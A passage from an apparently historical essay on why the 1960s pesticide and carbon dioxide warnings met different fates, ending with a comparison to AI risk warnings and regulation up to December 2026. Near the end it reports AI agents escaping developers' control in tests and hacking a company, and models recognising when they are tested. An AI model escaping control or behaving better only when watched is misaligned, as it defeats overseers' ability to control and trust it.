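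The Vietnam War made matters worse. Johnson greatly increased the number of American troops there in the summer of 1965, while the panels were drafting their report, and the war took up more and more of his time. PSAC drew most of its members from universities, where many scientists came to oppose the war, and this strained the committee's relations with a president who already thought it elitist.

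The war can explain only part of what happened to the carbon dioxide warning. Johnson's statement and the press summary already left out climate on the day the White House released the report, which was before most of the quarrel over Vietnam. PSAC's declining influence better explains why nobody in the White House returned to the subject in the next few years.

The carbon dioxide report was followed by another committee. All Our Yesterdays' *November 23, 1965* (2025) quotes Weart's remark that the typical next step was to ask the National Academy of Sciences for an authoritative report. In 1966 the Academy's experts saw no cause for dire warnings but advised the government to watch carbon dioxide closely. Leland Haworth, director of the National Science Foundation, mentioned the concern to Congress and in his agency's annual report, but the foundation paid for research and had no power over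 coal or oil.

Even carbon dioxide monitoring hardly expanded. In 1982 an official of the World Meteorological Organization found it "rather surprising" that nobody in the 1960s had shown more interest in measuring the gas at other remote places. Usted no se lo cree, a Spanish website on climate change, reproduces the passage from Hart and Victor that quotes him. The panel had asked for precise measurements over decades, and such a program needs a permanent office to defend its budget every year.

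Scientists tried to find such an office. In *Strategies of Research Policy Advocacy*, Hart describes how climate researchers looked for allies in a dispute among agencies and members of Congress over deliberate weather modification, such as making rain, and supported the side committed to their research. Later they borrowed the language of the environmental movement to interest a different set of agencies. Hart judges that none of their strategies was particularly successful and that others might have worked better. If he is right, the scientists' choice of strategies contributed to their trouble, along with their lack of power.

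In 1969 an Academy panel under Harvey Brooks complained that advisory reports often ended up "without a recipient other than the public at large". This describes the carbon dioxide appendix well, but the pesticide report had assigned jobs to named departments. An unwilling department can at least be sued, as the Department of Agriculture was, but in 1965 nobody had a legally enforceable duty to deal with carbon dioxide in the air.

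### The break in 1973

Nixon abolished PSAC and the White House science office in 1973. This did little harm to the follow-up on pesticides, because EPA already had that job. It mattered more for carbon dioxide, because the science office had drawn up the 1971 plan for monitoring stations and its staff could no longer revise the plan or press for the money. The White House did not have its own science office again until 1976.

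Individual scientists preserved some of this memory. Frank Press, who warned Carter about carbon dioxide in 1977, had been a member of PSAC when it approved the pesticide report. Revelle and MacDonald went on to lead new studies of carbon dioxide. Primack and von Hippel describe a "grapevine" of a few hundred scientists who sat on overlapping committees and passed ideas to high officials. This network kept carbon dioxide under discussion when no office did. But the scientists had to explain the problem again to each new set of officials, as Press did twelve years after the 1965 appendix.

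### The reorganisation of 1970

In 1970 the government changed who regulated pesticides, which makes it possible to test the institutional explanation. The proposal came from the Ash Council (1970), a group that advised Nixon on how to organise the executive branch. Its members reasoned that each department's main job, such as farming, transport or defence, would influence its view of the environment. They wanted a new agency to take over pesticide registration from the Department of Agriculture and to set standards independently of departments "whose interests may affect those standards".

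EPA opened seven months later. The Ash Council had no more formal authority than PSAC, but it offered a president a way to do something he had already promised. Its advice succeeded, so a lack of formal authority cannot fully explain PSAC's failures.

For DDT, the change of agency seems to have mattered a great deal. The Department of Agriculture was still defending DDT's use on cotton in December 1970. Ruckelshaus banned almost all the remaining crop uses 18 months after EPA took over. The hearing examiner had recommended keeping the essential uses, but Ruckelshaus overruled him. A Secretary of Agriculture would probably have accepted the same recommendation.

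The prosecution figures support the same conclusion. In fiscal year 1973 EPA referred more than 250 cases to the Department of Justice, compared with none in the ten years the auditors had examined. Congress had strengthened the pesticide law in October 1972, but many of the new provisions had not yet taken effect, so the stronger law explains little of the increase. However, GAO describes a steady rise since its 1968 audit, and embarrassment over that audit may explain some of the rise.

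EPA was reluctant to act against DDT at first. When the DDT case returned to the appeals court, EPA had replaced the Department of Agriculture as the defendant. It argued that the court could not review the refusal to suspend DDT, and that investigations of the remaining uses were still in progress. The agency was then only weeks old and had inherited the case, but it moved against every DDT product only after the court ordered it to. The lawsuit and the new agency both contributed to the ban, and it is hard to say which contributed more.

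Creating EPA also did not solve the problem of limited staff. About 32,000 pesticides were registered in June 1972, and inspectors had sampled only 7,000 of them in the previous four and a half years, including one product 85 times. EPA's laboratories tested only 19 percent of the samples from one 18-month period for safety, and found 16 percent of those defective. GAO examined the records of 48 defective products and found that EPA had told the manufacturers of two about the defects. EPA had no duty to promote farming, so a conflict of interest cannot explain these failures.

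Some hazards the PSAC panel identified persisted under both regulators. One was the insecticide parathion, whose limits in food the panel had wanted reviewed. GAO testified to Congress in 1992 that EPA put poisonings from one form of parathion at about 350 a year.

### An agency with the power, and no action on carbon dioxide

The institutional explanation does not easily explain what happened with carbon dioxide. From the end of 1970 EPA had broad authority over air pollution, as the Supreme Court later confirmed, and it was independent of the departments that promoted coal and oil. Yet it did not limit greenhouse gases for about 40 years. Ignorance does not explain the delay well, because Oreskes and colleagues show that people around Nixon knew of the problem while they were designing the agency. DuBridge had discussed it on the television programme *Meet the Press* in December 1969.

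Defenders of the explanation can reply that EPA inherited pesticides as a working responsibility, with files, staff, a list of products and a lawsuit. No agency inherited carbon dioxide in this way, and the reorganisation left the work on it divided, as the table shows.

| Task | Before the reorganisation | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring carbon dioxide in the air | Environmental Science Services Administration, in the Department of Commerce | National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, also in Commerce |
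| Controlling air pollution | National Air Pollution Control Administration, in Health, Education, and Welfare | EPA |
| Paying for climate research | Several agencies | Several agencies |
| Advising the president | Science adviser and PSAC | Council on Environmental Quality, with the science adviser and PSAC until 1973 |

The Environmental Science Services Administration might have become part of EPA, but the Ash Council was split over the move. Some members thought it would be a valuable core for the new agency's monitoring, while others thought EPA could arrange to use its services. Including most of it would have more than doubled EPA's staff, from about 6,000 to 13,150. Nixon left it in the Commerce Department, so the officials who tracked the rise in carbon dioxide worked in a different part of the government from those who could have limited it.

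The reply also fits the role that outsiders played. EPA acted on DDT after environmental groups petitioned and sued. The petition that led to *Massachusetts v. EPA* did not reach the agency until 1999, so for almost three decades nobody used the law to force a decision about carbon dioxide.

This account works well for the 1970s, when EPA was busy with pollution that was already making people ill, but less well for later decades. The Ash Council had wanted EPA to follow environmental trends and to recommend changes in national policy "well in advance of the expected consequence". EPA did not need to own the instruments on Mauna Loa to do that, because the measurements were public.

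This account also cannot explain EPA's response to the 1999 petition, which put the question to the right agency in the proper form. In 2003 EPA refused to regulate greenhouse gases from cars, arguing that it lacked the authority and that regulating them would be unwise even if it had it. President George W. Bush, who could dismiss the agency's head, had come out against limits on carbon dioxide from power plants in 2001.

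## The view that industry blocked action

Companies that sold pesticides or fuel stood to lose money from limits on them, and Johnson's own advisers expected opposition. In November 1964 the task force that later became the Environmental Pollution Panel expected mayors, scientific societies and conservation groups to support its programme, but it predicted "substantial industry opposition", both "overt and covert" (President Johnson's Task Force on Environmental Pollution, 1964). It named four likely opponents: the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the national associations of manufacturers, chemical companies and car makers.

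The task force expected these groups to oppose stronger federal controls but to support research. The carbon dioxide panel asked for little except research, so if the task force was right, industry had little reason to fight it. The pesticide panel had asked for limits, and the chemical companies were already fighting before its report came out.

### The strongest case

The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway make the general argument in *Merchants of Doubt*. According to the summary in Environment & Society Portal's *Industrial and Agricultural Interests Fight Back*, they argue that corporations took methods developed to counter research on smoking and used them to spread doubt about DDT, acid rain, ozone depletion and global warming.

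Benjamin Franta, a historian who has searched archives for oil industry documents, makes the most detailed case that industry blocked action on carbon dioxide. In *How the Most Important Fact of Global Warming Has Been Obscured*, he argues that by 1980 scientists inside and outside the industry knew that preventing severe warming required starting to replace fossil fuels immediately. Researchers commonly thought that replacing one energy source with another took about fifty years, so each year of delay made more warming unavoidable. Studies from 1977 to 1983 estimated that a prompt start could hold carbon dioxide to between 400 and 460 parts per million. Steve Knisely, a planner at Exxon, found in 1979 that the world could burn only about a fifth of its recoverable fossil fuel before carbon dioxide doubled.

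In Franta's account, the companies responded by disputing the science, exaggerating the cost of controls and promoting remedies that would not reduce fuel sales. He concedes that others share the blame, including the economists William Nordhaus and Thomas Schelling, who argued in the Academy's 1983 report that adapting to warming would probably cost less than preventing it. Oreskes and Conway found that the physicist Alvin Weinberg called that report "seriously flawed in its underlying analysis" when he reviewed it.

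### The campaign against Carson

The chemical companies attacked *Silent Spring* before it was in the shops. Krupke and colleagues report that Velsicol, the only maker of chlordane and heptachlor, threatened to sue the *New Yorker*. It also hinted to Carson's publisher that she might be part of a plot to reduce Western food supplies to the level of the communist countries. In October 1962 Monsanto distributed 5,000 copies of "The Desolate Year", a parody in which a country without pesticides suffers famine and disease. (The Environment & Society Portal dates the parody to 1963, but Distillations, a history of science magazine, also puts it in the month after the book came out.)

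The National Agricultural Chemicals Association, the pesticide makers' trade group, hired a public relations firm and spent more than $250,000. The Environment & Society Portal gives the sum as $25,000, but this is probably missing a zero, since a commentary on the 1962 newspaper article *'Silent Spring' is Now Noisy Summer* also gives more than $250,000. The association warned newspaper and magazine editors that favourable reviews might cost them advertising. DuPont, Shell, Dow and other companies also hired publicists.

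Some of the campaign reached people as independent scientific opinion. The Manufacturing Chemists' Association reprinted the hostile reviews by Darby and Stare and worked with a nutrition foundation, supported by 54 food and chemical companies, to distribute them. The Agriculture Department's research service publicly said that it shared Carson's concern about misuse, but secretly gave the trade association material against her. In a speech after the book appeared, Carson predicted "heavy doses of tranquilizing information".

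The campaign did not stop the book or the PSAC inquiry. Mart (2010) finds in *Rhetoric and Response* that most press stories about *Silent Spring* were favourable, although Krupke and colleagues list critical reviews in *Time*, *Newsweek* and other large publications. The industry's best-known spokesman, Robert White-Stevens of American Cyanamid, appeared with Carson on CBS in April 1963 before 10 to 15 million viewers. He said that following her would return people to the Dark Ages. She was calm, he seemed abrasive, and the programme increased distrust of the industry. The trade group's budget was also small compared with the market it was defending, which was soon worth about 4,000 times as much a year.

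### After the pesticide report

The PSAC report quietened many of Carson's critics, according to the Environment & Society Portal, but the trade association kept opposing the report's boldest recommendation. Its president, Parke Brinkley, testified to the Senate in late June 1963, six weeks after the report. Long-lasting insecticides such as DDT had a real advantage for farmers, who could apply them seldom and in small quantities. *The Pest-Ridden Spring* (1963), an article in *Time*, reports Brinkley's argument that this made them too valuable to discard.

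Mitchell Zavon, a Cincinnati health official who also advised Shell Chemical, told the senators that after 20 years of looking, there was "no evidence" of subtle long-term effects on people. The panel had treated the same lack of evidence as a reason for more testing.

Some of the industry's claims were wrong. White-Stevens used the Audubon Society's annual bird count to argue that robins had increased by nearly 1,200 percent in two decades. Scientists quickly refuted this argument when it appeared in a journal in 1964, but farm newsletters and newspaper columns had already spread it.

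According to *Time*, the industry considered "intelligent controls" desirable. Mart's history suggests a reason. Carson's supporters, anxious to show that she was not an extremist, stressed that she opposed only the "misuse" and "indiscriminate" use of pesticides. This implied that pesticides had a proper use, and the companies could agree with that. The columnist Joseph Alsop thought the PSAC report about as effective as "an old lady's moral lecture to a confirmed drunk". American farmers' use of pesticides doubled between 1962 and 1994.

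The industry therefore defended its market much better than it defended DDT. Most manufacturers had stopped making DDT by 1971, and a company that sold the substitutes could gain from a ban. The delay most directly traceable to companies lasted only 17 months of the nine years between the report and the ban. It ran from EPA's notices of January 1971 to its final order, while the firms still selling DDT used their right to a hearing.

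### Jamie Whitten's subcommittee

Farm-state members of Congress could protect pesticides more quietly than the trade association could. Jamie Whitten, a Mississippi Democrat, chaired the House subcommittee that decided the Agriculture Department's budget. He also wrote a reply to Carson, *That We May Live* (1966). The Kirkus review quotes his view that pesticides were "essential to modern farming" and his plea to readers not to accept "the fantasy of *Silent Spring*" as fact.

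The Johnson administration's request for $29 million more for pesticide work went to Whitten, who opened the hearing on 20 July 1964. In its justification, printed by the House Committee on Appropriations, the department wrote that the importance of pesticides "cannot be overemphasized" and that public decisions about chemicals should not be based on emotion. It asked for $500,000 for economic research, partly to find out how restrictions would affect farm production. None of this would have offended Whitten, and the department may well have drafted it with him in mind.

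It is harder to show that he blocked anything, because an official who needs a chairman's approval every year can drop a proposal the chairman would dislike without leaving a record. The department cancelled DDT for dozens of food crops but went on defending it for cotton, a major crop in Mississippi. That is consistent with deference to him, but the department also believed that cotton growers had no adequate substitute, which would also explain the decision. Farm-state members did not resist every limit on pesticides. The bill that ended protest registration in May 1964 went through the House Agriculture Committee.

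### What the oil industry heard in 1965

A few days after the White House released the 1965 report, Frank Ikard, the president of the American Petroleum Institute, described it at the annual meeting of the institute, the American oil industry's main trade association. Franta (2018) brought the speech to light in *Early oil industry knowledge of CO2 and global warming*. According to Franta's later article in The Conversation, Ikard said there was still time to save the world from the "catastrophic consequences of pollution", but that "time is running out".

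Ikard summarised the report without saying that he agreed with it. But he called the build-up of carbon dioxide one of its "most important predictions" and repeated the warning about marked changes in climate by 2000. The oil executives in his audience heard a clearer account of the danger than anyone who relied on the White House's public statements, which had not mentioned climate.

Franta also emphasises Ikard's statement to his members that a "nonpolluting means of powering automobiles, buses, and trucks" was likely to become a national necessity. Franta presents this as a response to the climate warning. But the carbon dioxide appendix did not mention any alternative to fossil fuels, so the line must come from another part of the report. Listeners in 1965 could easily have thought it was about smog.

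Ikard responded by calling for more lobbying. Climate Files' *1965 API President "Meeting the Challenges of 1966"*, a summary of the speech, quotes his prediction that the report would "fan emotions, raise fears, and bring demands for action". He wanted members to speak to the government with one voice, and he said the industry had warned Johnson that "false starts" could waste money and time. The speech came in a year of new federal laws on water and air pollution, which were a more immediate concern to oil companies than carbon dioxide. It shows that the industry's leaders knew of the climate warning and planned to resist hasty regulation in general, but nobody had yet proposed a limit on carbon dioxide.

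### The consultants' paper of 1968

In 1968 the Petroleum Institute's own consultants told it much the same thing that PSAC had told the president. Elmer Robinson and R. C. Robbins of the Stanford Research Institute, the industry's main adviser on pollution, reviewed the gases that people were putting into the air. Inside Climate News' *CO2's Role in Global Warming Has Been on the Oil Industry's Radar* reports that Robinson and Robbins based their account mostly on the 1965 appendix. They called carbon dioxide the only air pollutant "proven to be of global importance" to the environment, and thought it ironic that the gas caused so little concern.

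They went further than the PSAC panel in one respect. Franta reports in *Early oil industry disinformation on global warming* that they recommended work on systems to bring carbon dioxide emissions "under control".

Franta also quotes Robinson and Robbins as writing that significant temperature changes were "almost certain" by 2000 and that there seemed to be "no doubt" that the damage could be severe. The PSAC panel had used "almost certainly" only for changes in the stratosphere, so Robinson and Robbins may have overstated their source. As quoted by Inside Climate News, they also began the sentence about damage by admitting that "we are unsure as to what our long-lived pollutants are doing", which Franta's quotation omits.

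The industry was more guarded in public. In 1971 Robinson told a petroleum congress in Moscow that carbon dioxide might be a serious problem, but that simply concluding the world would become much warmer did not seem justified. In 1972 the National Petroleum Council, a body of oil executives that advised the government, wrote that it would take until at least 2000 to decide whether temperatures were rising significantly. It added that if major changes proved necessary then, society could find "alternative social or technological solutions". The council cited Robinson and Robbins but was more cautious than they had been. Its advice to wait was self-serving, but it was close to what government scientists were then saying. Nixon's science adviser had also called the effect on climate unclear.

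### *Two Energy Futures*

Franta's best evidence of outright deception is *Two Energy Futures*, a policy booklet the Petroleum Institute published in August 1980. The institute acknowledged that some scientists expected carbon dioxide to warm the world, but wrote that others were "more sanguine" and named the astronomer Carl Sagan as someone who saw a counteracting cooling effect.

Sagan was not sanguine. He and two colleagues had written in *Science* that people had cooled the earth by about 1°C over thousands of years by clearing forests and creating deserts, which made the land reflect more sunlight. People could cause another 1°C of cooling by 2100 only if they stripped nearly all the remaining land or turned it to desert, and even this would offset only part of the warming from fossil fuels. The institute had relied on a magazine's summary of the paper, so its staff may have misread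 the argument rather than deliberately misrepresented it. But the mistake helped the institute's case, and its staff had better information.

Six months earlier John Laurmann, a Stanford engineer, had briefed the institute's task force on carbon dioxide, which included people from Exxon, Texaco and Standard Oil of Ohio. His slide gave these forecasts if production trends continued:

| Warming | Year | Laurmann's description |
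|---|---|---|
| 1°C | 2005 | "Barely noticeable" |
| 2.5°C | 2038 | "Major economic consequences" |
| 5°C | 2067 | "Globally catastrophic effects" |

The booklet left this out and promised that expanding coal and synthetic fuels would cause "no significant damage to the environment".

Franta is right that the institute misled its readers. The effect on policy is much less clear, because the institute was defending a policy that the government had already adopted. Carter had proposed his synthetic fuels programme more than a year before the booklet appeared, and Congress had approved it that June.

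### Research with a stake in lawsuits

Much of this history comes from people connected with lawsuits against oil companies. Franta states in his paper on the 1980 booklet that he has served as a consulting expert in climate litigation. That paper and the one on Ikard's speech received funding from the Center for Climate Integrity, an advocacy group that supports such suits. The Center for International Environmental Law, which supplied the documents on the 1968 paper, published its findings while several state attorneys general were investigating the companies. Its president, Carroll Muffett, told Inside Climate News that the records could support claims that the companies had failed to warn consumers.

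These connections are a reason to check how the documents have been selected and shortened, but not to doubt that they are genuine, and anyone can compare the institute's words with Sagan's. Plaintiffs need proof of what companies knew, and a researcher looking for that proof will naturally stress the boldest sentence in a technical paper. The companies have an interest too, and Exxon has replied that its scientists at the time thought many important questions remained unanswered.

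### The missing twenty years

The main objection to blaming industry is timing. Historians usually date organised denial of climate science from 1989, when several industries founded the Global Climate Coalition to dispute the science and lobby against controls. The oil companies had begun to coordinate a year earlier, at a meeting in Paris. Franta describes a plan that Duane LeVine, an Exxon manager, sent to dozens of oil companies in 1990. It was to stress the uncertainties, call for more research, and portray controls as too expensive. The plan used calls for research, which the PSAC panel had made in good faith 25 years earlier, as a way to prevent limits.

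Industry denial that began in 1989 cannot explain government inaction between 1965 and 1988. Franta notes that the journalist Nathaniel Rich and oil industry representatives have both used this gap to argue that the companies bear little or no responsibility for the inaction of the 1980s. Franta's discovery of the 1980 booklet shortens the gap by nine years, but nearly 15 years still separate the booklet from the PSAC report. By 1980 the government had already failed to adopt the 1971 monitoring plan. Industry opposition is a poor explanation for that failure, since the task force had expected industry to support research.

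Even if the companies had no part in the early neglect of the PSAC warning, they could still have a large share of the responsibility for what followed. Carbon dioxide stood at about 353 parts per million in 1989, so roughly half of the rise since pre-industrial times has come later.

### Lobbying before denial

One reply to the timing objection is that industry did not need to deny climate science in the 1960s, because ordinary lobbying over smog and energy protected it well enough. There is good evidence for the lobbying. When Los Angeles and other places began to regulate smog after the Second World War, the Petroleum Institute and similar groups set up the Smoke and Fumes Committee. It commissioned research from the Stanford Research Institute and others, which gave the companies material for a long fight against rules that they said rested on flawed science. *Revealed* (John 2024) argues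 that the groups on the task force's list were also working by 1965 to limit efforts against air pollution.

The best example of lobbying that got a result is from 1980. Carroll Wilson, a business professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed a World Coal Study with support from fossil fuel companies. He asked President Carter to seek a tripling of coal production by 1990 in the seven large industrial democracies. When someone told him this was unrealistic, he reportedly answered, "Doubling then!" That year, the seven governments adopted the goal of doubling production. They were short of oil and already wanted coal, so Wilson did not have to persuade them that carbon dioxide was harmless.

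The reply is weaker for the years just after the warning. None of these documents from 1965 to 1979 shows a company opposing a particular limit on carbon dioxide. Lobbying may have discouraged anyone from proposing one, but so may the cost of replacing coal and oil, and the two effects are hard to separate. Industry also lost the largest fight over air pollution in those years, when Congress greatly strengthened federal controls in the Clean Air Act of 1970. The task force had expected the four business groups to oppose stronger federal controls.

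### The government's own part

James Gustave Speth puts more of the blame on the federal government. He chaired the Council on Environmental Quality in April 1980, when Carter's science adviser objected angrily to its draft report on carbon dioxide. Speth's *They Knew* (2021) argues that successive administrations understood the danger and went on promoting fossil fuels. The book began as an expert report for the young plaintiffs in *Juliana v. United States*, who sued the government over its support for those fuels.

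Speth's account avoids a problem in Franta's. Companies could mislead the public by keeping their own studies secret, but they could not hide the basic danger from officials who had the 1965 report and later the Charney report. Officials who promoted coal in 1979 already had the warning.

Johnson had his own reasons to favour fuel and cars. John notes that two oil companies, Humble and Magnolia, were the first contributors to his 1937 campaign for Congress, though a donation made 28 years earlier is weak evidence about his decisions in 1965. His hopes for the economy probably mattered more. RenewEconomy's *A 50th anniversary few remember* quotes him privately urging a campaign to get families to drive to Wyoming and Colorado, so that "we'll make more automobiles, and sell more!" In his message to Congress in February 1965, he promised talks with industry officials to eliminate or substantially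 reduce pollution from cars. Engineers could do this for the gases that cause smog, but any engine that burns petrol produces carbon dioxide.

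## Comparison with warnings about AI

On 30 May 2023, 352 AI scientists and other prominent people signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two of the companies building the most advanced systems. *AI's dangers* (2023), a column in The New Daily, likens the episode to the early warnings about the greenhouse effect. According to the column, most of the signatories then "went back to developing AI as fast as they could". Such comparisons are common, but most concern climate politics as a whole rather than the 1965 report, and few writers compare AI with pesticides.

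### Writers who see a likeness

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, compared the risks of AI to climate change in October 2023. Slashdot's *AI Risk Must Be Treated As Seriously As Climate Crisis* quotes him as saying that the world took too long to organise a response to climate change.

*Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence*, an article in *Resources*, calls AI "climate change on steroids". Both dangers are global and perhaps irreversible, but some experts expect an AI catastrophe within years, while the greatest climate risks are decades or centuries away. The article adds that researchers have designed many good climate policies that the federal government never adopted, and raises the question of whether the same will happen with AI policy. Frank Press's 1977 memo to Carter is an early example of usable advice that had little effect.

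*Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate campaigner, tries to explain why warnings stall. Campaigners long assumed that people who knew the facts would press governments to act, a belief close to the one Howe criticised in climate scientists. Disasters did not bring proportionate action either. The essay borrows the writer Roman Krznaric's idea that rapid change needs a crisis, a disruptive movement and ready ideas, and argues that AI still lacks a broad movement. The two PSAC cases fit this idea fairly well, because outside groups went to court over DDT decades before anyone petitioned the EPA about carbon dioxide.

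Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* is more hopeful. Solar panels cost about 400 times as much in 1975 as they did when the article appeared in 2023, and decades of patient work made possible policies that voters would once have rejected. But about 72 percent of the rise in carbon dioxide has come since the 1965 report, so patience had serious consequences even with climate change, the slower danger. The article itself predicts that AI will move faster, "possibly much faster".

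Munteanu starts from Carson in *The Insidious Threat of Artificial Intelligence* and argues that a technology can work as intended, as DDT did, and still do harm elsewhere. This is a good reason to look for side effects of AI, but it offers little guidance on how governments respond once someone finds them.

### Warnings that help to sell the product

Steffen (2026), in *Is AI digital coal?*, also finds the parallels strong, but thinks they fail in one respect. Some people in AI gain money or status by describing the worst that could happen, as if Exxon had boasted in 1972 that its oil would melt the ice caps. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, similarly argues that talk of extinction advertises how powerful the technology is.

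Kayser-Bril takes this argument furthest in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (2026). In 1953, American cigarette makers answered the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. In Kayser-Bril's account, AI companies did something new in 2023. While European politicians were negotiating a law against existing harms such as discrimination, the companies drew attention to future catastrophes instead. The president of the European Commission repeated the extinction statement that September, praised voluntary rules, and later pushed to weaken the law.

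That sequence does not prove that the warnings caused the weakening. The Commission's 2021 draft had no separate rules for the general-purpose models behind chatbots. Negotiators added some before the law passed in 2024, including extra duties for the most powerful models, so concern about advanced AI also made the law stricter.

A company can also profit from a true warning. Some people who warn about AI have nothing to sell, or have given up a good position to speak. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of AI, left Google in 2023 and then began campaigning publicly about its dangers.

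### What governments had done by December 2026

Governments responded quickly with research and monitoring. In November 2023, Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute to test advanced models, and other countries have followed. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews the evidence for governments but, like the carbon dioxide appendix, proposes no limits. Its first full edition appeared in January 2025 and its second in February 2026.

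The Ethics Centre contrasts "a handful of underfunded national AI Safety Institutes" with the treaties, disclosure laws and hundreds of billions of dollars devoted to climate change. But that compares about three years of work on AI with forty on climate. Three years after the 1965 report, the United States still budgeted very little for climate change research, so by that standard governments have been quicker to study AI.

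Administrative change also came early, but it lasted less than 15 months. President Biden issued an executive order on AI five months after the extinction statement. Senator Jon Ossoff, quoted in McKibben's *The Two Horsemen, Riding in Formation* (2026), points out that President Trump rescinded it on his first day back in office.

On 2 June 2026 Trump issued his own order, which Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* describes as a response to serious national security concerns about the most powerful AI. The order called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, another leading developer, to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI then limited the first release of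 a new model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), which recounts these events, concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice.

On the scale of responses used for the PSAC reports, the order is an administrative change, but the forced withdrawal was a binding limit, though it lasted only 19 days. Officials in 1965 had no comparable power over coal or oil. Both PSAC reports were published, whereas the Trump administration will not disclose how its AI testing framework operates, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026). Outsiders therefore cannot easily judge whether the testing affects which models companies release.

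The European Union has the broadest binding rules. Under the timetable of its AI Act, companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents, since August 2025, and the European Commission can fine them from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing another part of the Act, on high-risk uses such as hiring, to as late as December 2027. In the United States, a 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents.

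Congress has not passed a comparable law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, though they differ in how far they would go.

| Proposal | Main backer | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
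| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Approval required before an advanced model is released |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | One Republican backer so far | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for models' unintended actions against third parties; power to require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The Commerce Department exists largely to promote American business. All three proposals would therefore risk the kind of conflict of interest that the government removed in 1970 by moving pesticide registration out of the Department of Agriculture.

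So far, the American response to AI has been more like its response to pesticides than its response to carbon dioxide. Officials changed their own procedures within months. Congress has been slower to impose binding rules on companies, but it is considering bills. In the three years after the 1965 report, Congress did not come close to limiting carbon dioxide.

### Where the cases are alike

The worst harm that people predict from AI, human extinction, has not happened, just as nobody in 1965 had traced any damage to added carbon dioxide. There have been smaller incidents, however. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, recounts how OpenAI reported in late July that some of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped its control during a test and hacked the technology company Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed similar cases. These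 incidents are evidence that developers can temporarily lose control of a system, but they are far less severe than extinction. The pesticide panel's evidence, which included dead robins, was much closer to the harm it feared, because it feared the same kind of damage over a wider area.

Forecasts about AI differ even more than those of 1965 did. The carbon dioxide panel gave a wide range for warming, but it could name the assumptions that made the range wide. Experts on AI disagree about whether a catastrophe is likely at all. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) cites a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought the technology could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Ball (2026) replies in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that most predictions by people who work in AI have been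 wrong. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* recommends dealing with more urgent harms first.

### Where they differ

AI developers warn the public about their own products. The closest the oil industry came to this in 1965 was Ikard's speech to its own executives. In September 2026 AI leaders expressed support for slowing their research, something McKibben says has never happened in forty years of the climate fight.

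This makes it harder to attribute inaction on AI to industry denial. Industry influence could still play a part, because a company can support regulation in general while opposing each specific rule. *Resources* adds that without federal rules no company has an incentive to slow down alone, so even sincere warnings from developers may not change their behavior.

The public is already worried about AI. Dahlgren, in *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, reports that 50 percent of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in September 2025, up from 37 percent in 2021. Some of this concern may reflect a more general pessimism. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* cites the psychologist Tali Sharot's finding that people tend to be hopeful about their own future but pessimistic about their country's. The worry is also mostly about risks other than extinction. In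 an Anthropic survey cited in *Notes from the other existential risk*, 64 percent named job loss, while an AI that escapes control came last at 27 percent. A government could therefore respond to public concern with measures on jobs without acting on the warnings about extinction.

The benefits of AI are also more obvious than any at issue in the carbon dioxide debate. The same essay remarks that nobody claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer. In this respect AI is more like pesticides, whose benefits the 1963 panel readily acknowledged.

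Hinton thinks a remedy is harder to find for AI than for climate change. In Fortune (2023), he calls the climate remedy obvious, "just stop burning carbon", but says that with AI "it's not at all clear what you should do". But the 1965 panel did not propose burning less carbon, and later advisers who saw the need for it had little more success, so an obvious remedy is not enough.

Substitutes helped end the use of DDT, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) partly credits substitutes for the ozone treaty as well. Second Thoughts says that safe AI is unlikely ever to be cheaper than unsafe AI, but that safety measures will probably cost very little compared with rebuilding the world's energy supply.

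Binding limits should be easier to enforce on AI than on carbon dioxide emissions because fewer organisations are involved. *Notes from the other existential risk* counts a handful of leading developers and a dozen or two states that matter, against billions of emitters. But DDT had only one American manufacturer left by 1971, and the case over it still took 17 months.

The speed of change may be the most important difference. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tracks the length of task that a model can complete in half of its attempts, where length is the time a skilled person needs. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) reports that this length doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks, or grows roughly tenfold a year. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start.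 At METR's rate, the length would double five times in that period, so models would be handling tasks 32 times as long by the time the rules applied.

The speed of AI development weakens the economic argument for waiting, which was reasonable in 1965 because carbon dioxide was rising slowly. Evidence also becomes outdated quickly, since a careful study of one model may describe a system its developer has already replaced.

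### Whether AI has a Mauna Loa record

Second Thoughts argues that warming is objectively measurable, "unlike AI capabilities and (especially) risks". METR's time horizon is one of the better candidates for a comparable record, because it gives one number in a familiar unit that anyone can follow over time.

METR's time horizon is a much less secure measurement than Keeling's on Mauna Loa. A molecule of carbon dioxide is the same everywhere, but a time horizon depends on which tasks the testers choose, and METR has had to write new, harder ones as models improved. Models can also notice that they are being tested. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) describes a rerun of a scenario in which a model had attacked a real software project. Newer models attacked less but more often said they were being tested. It is hard to tell from such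 a result whether the newer models are safer or only better at recognising a test.

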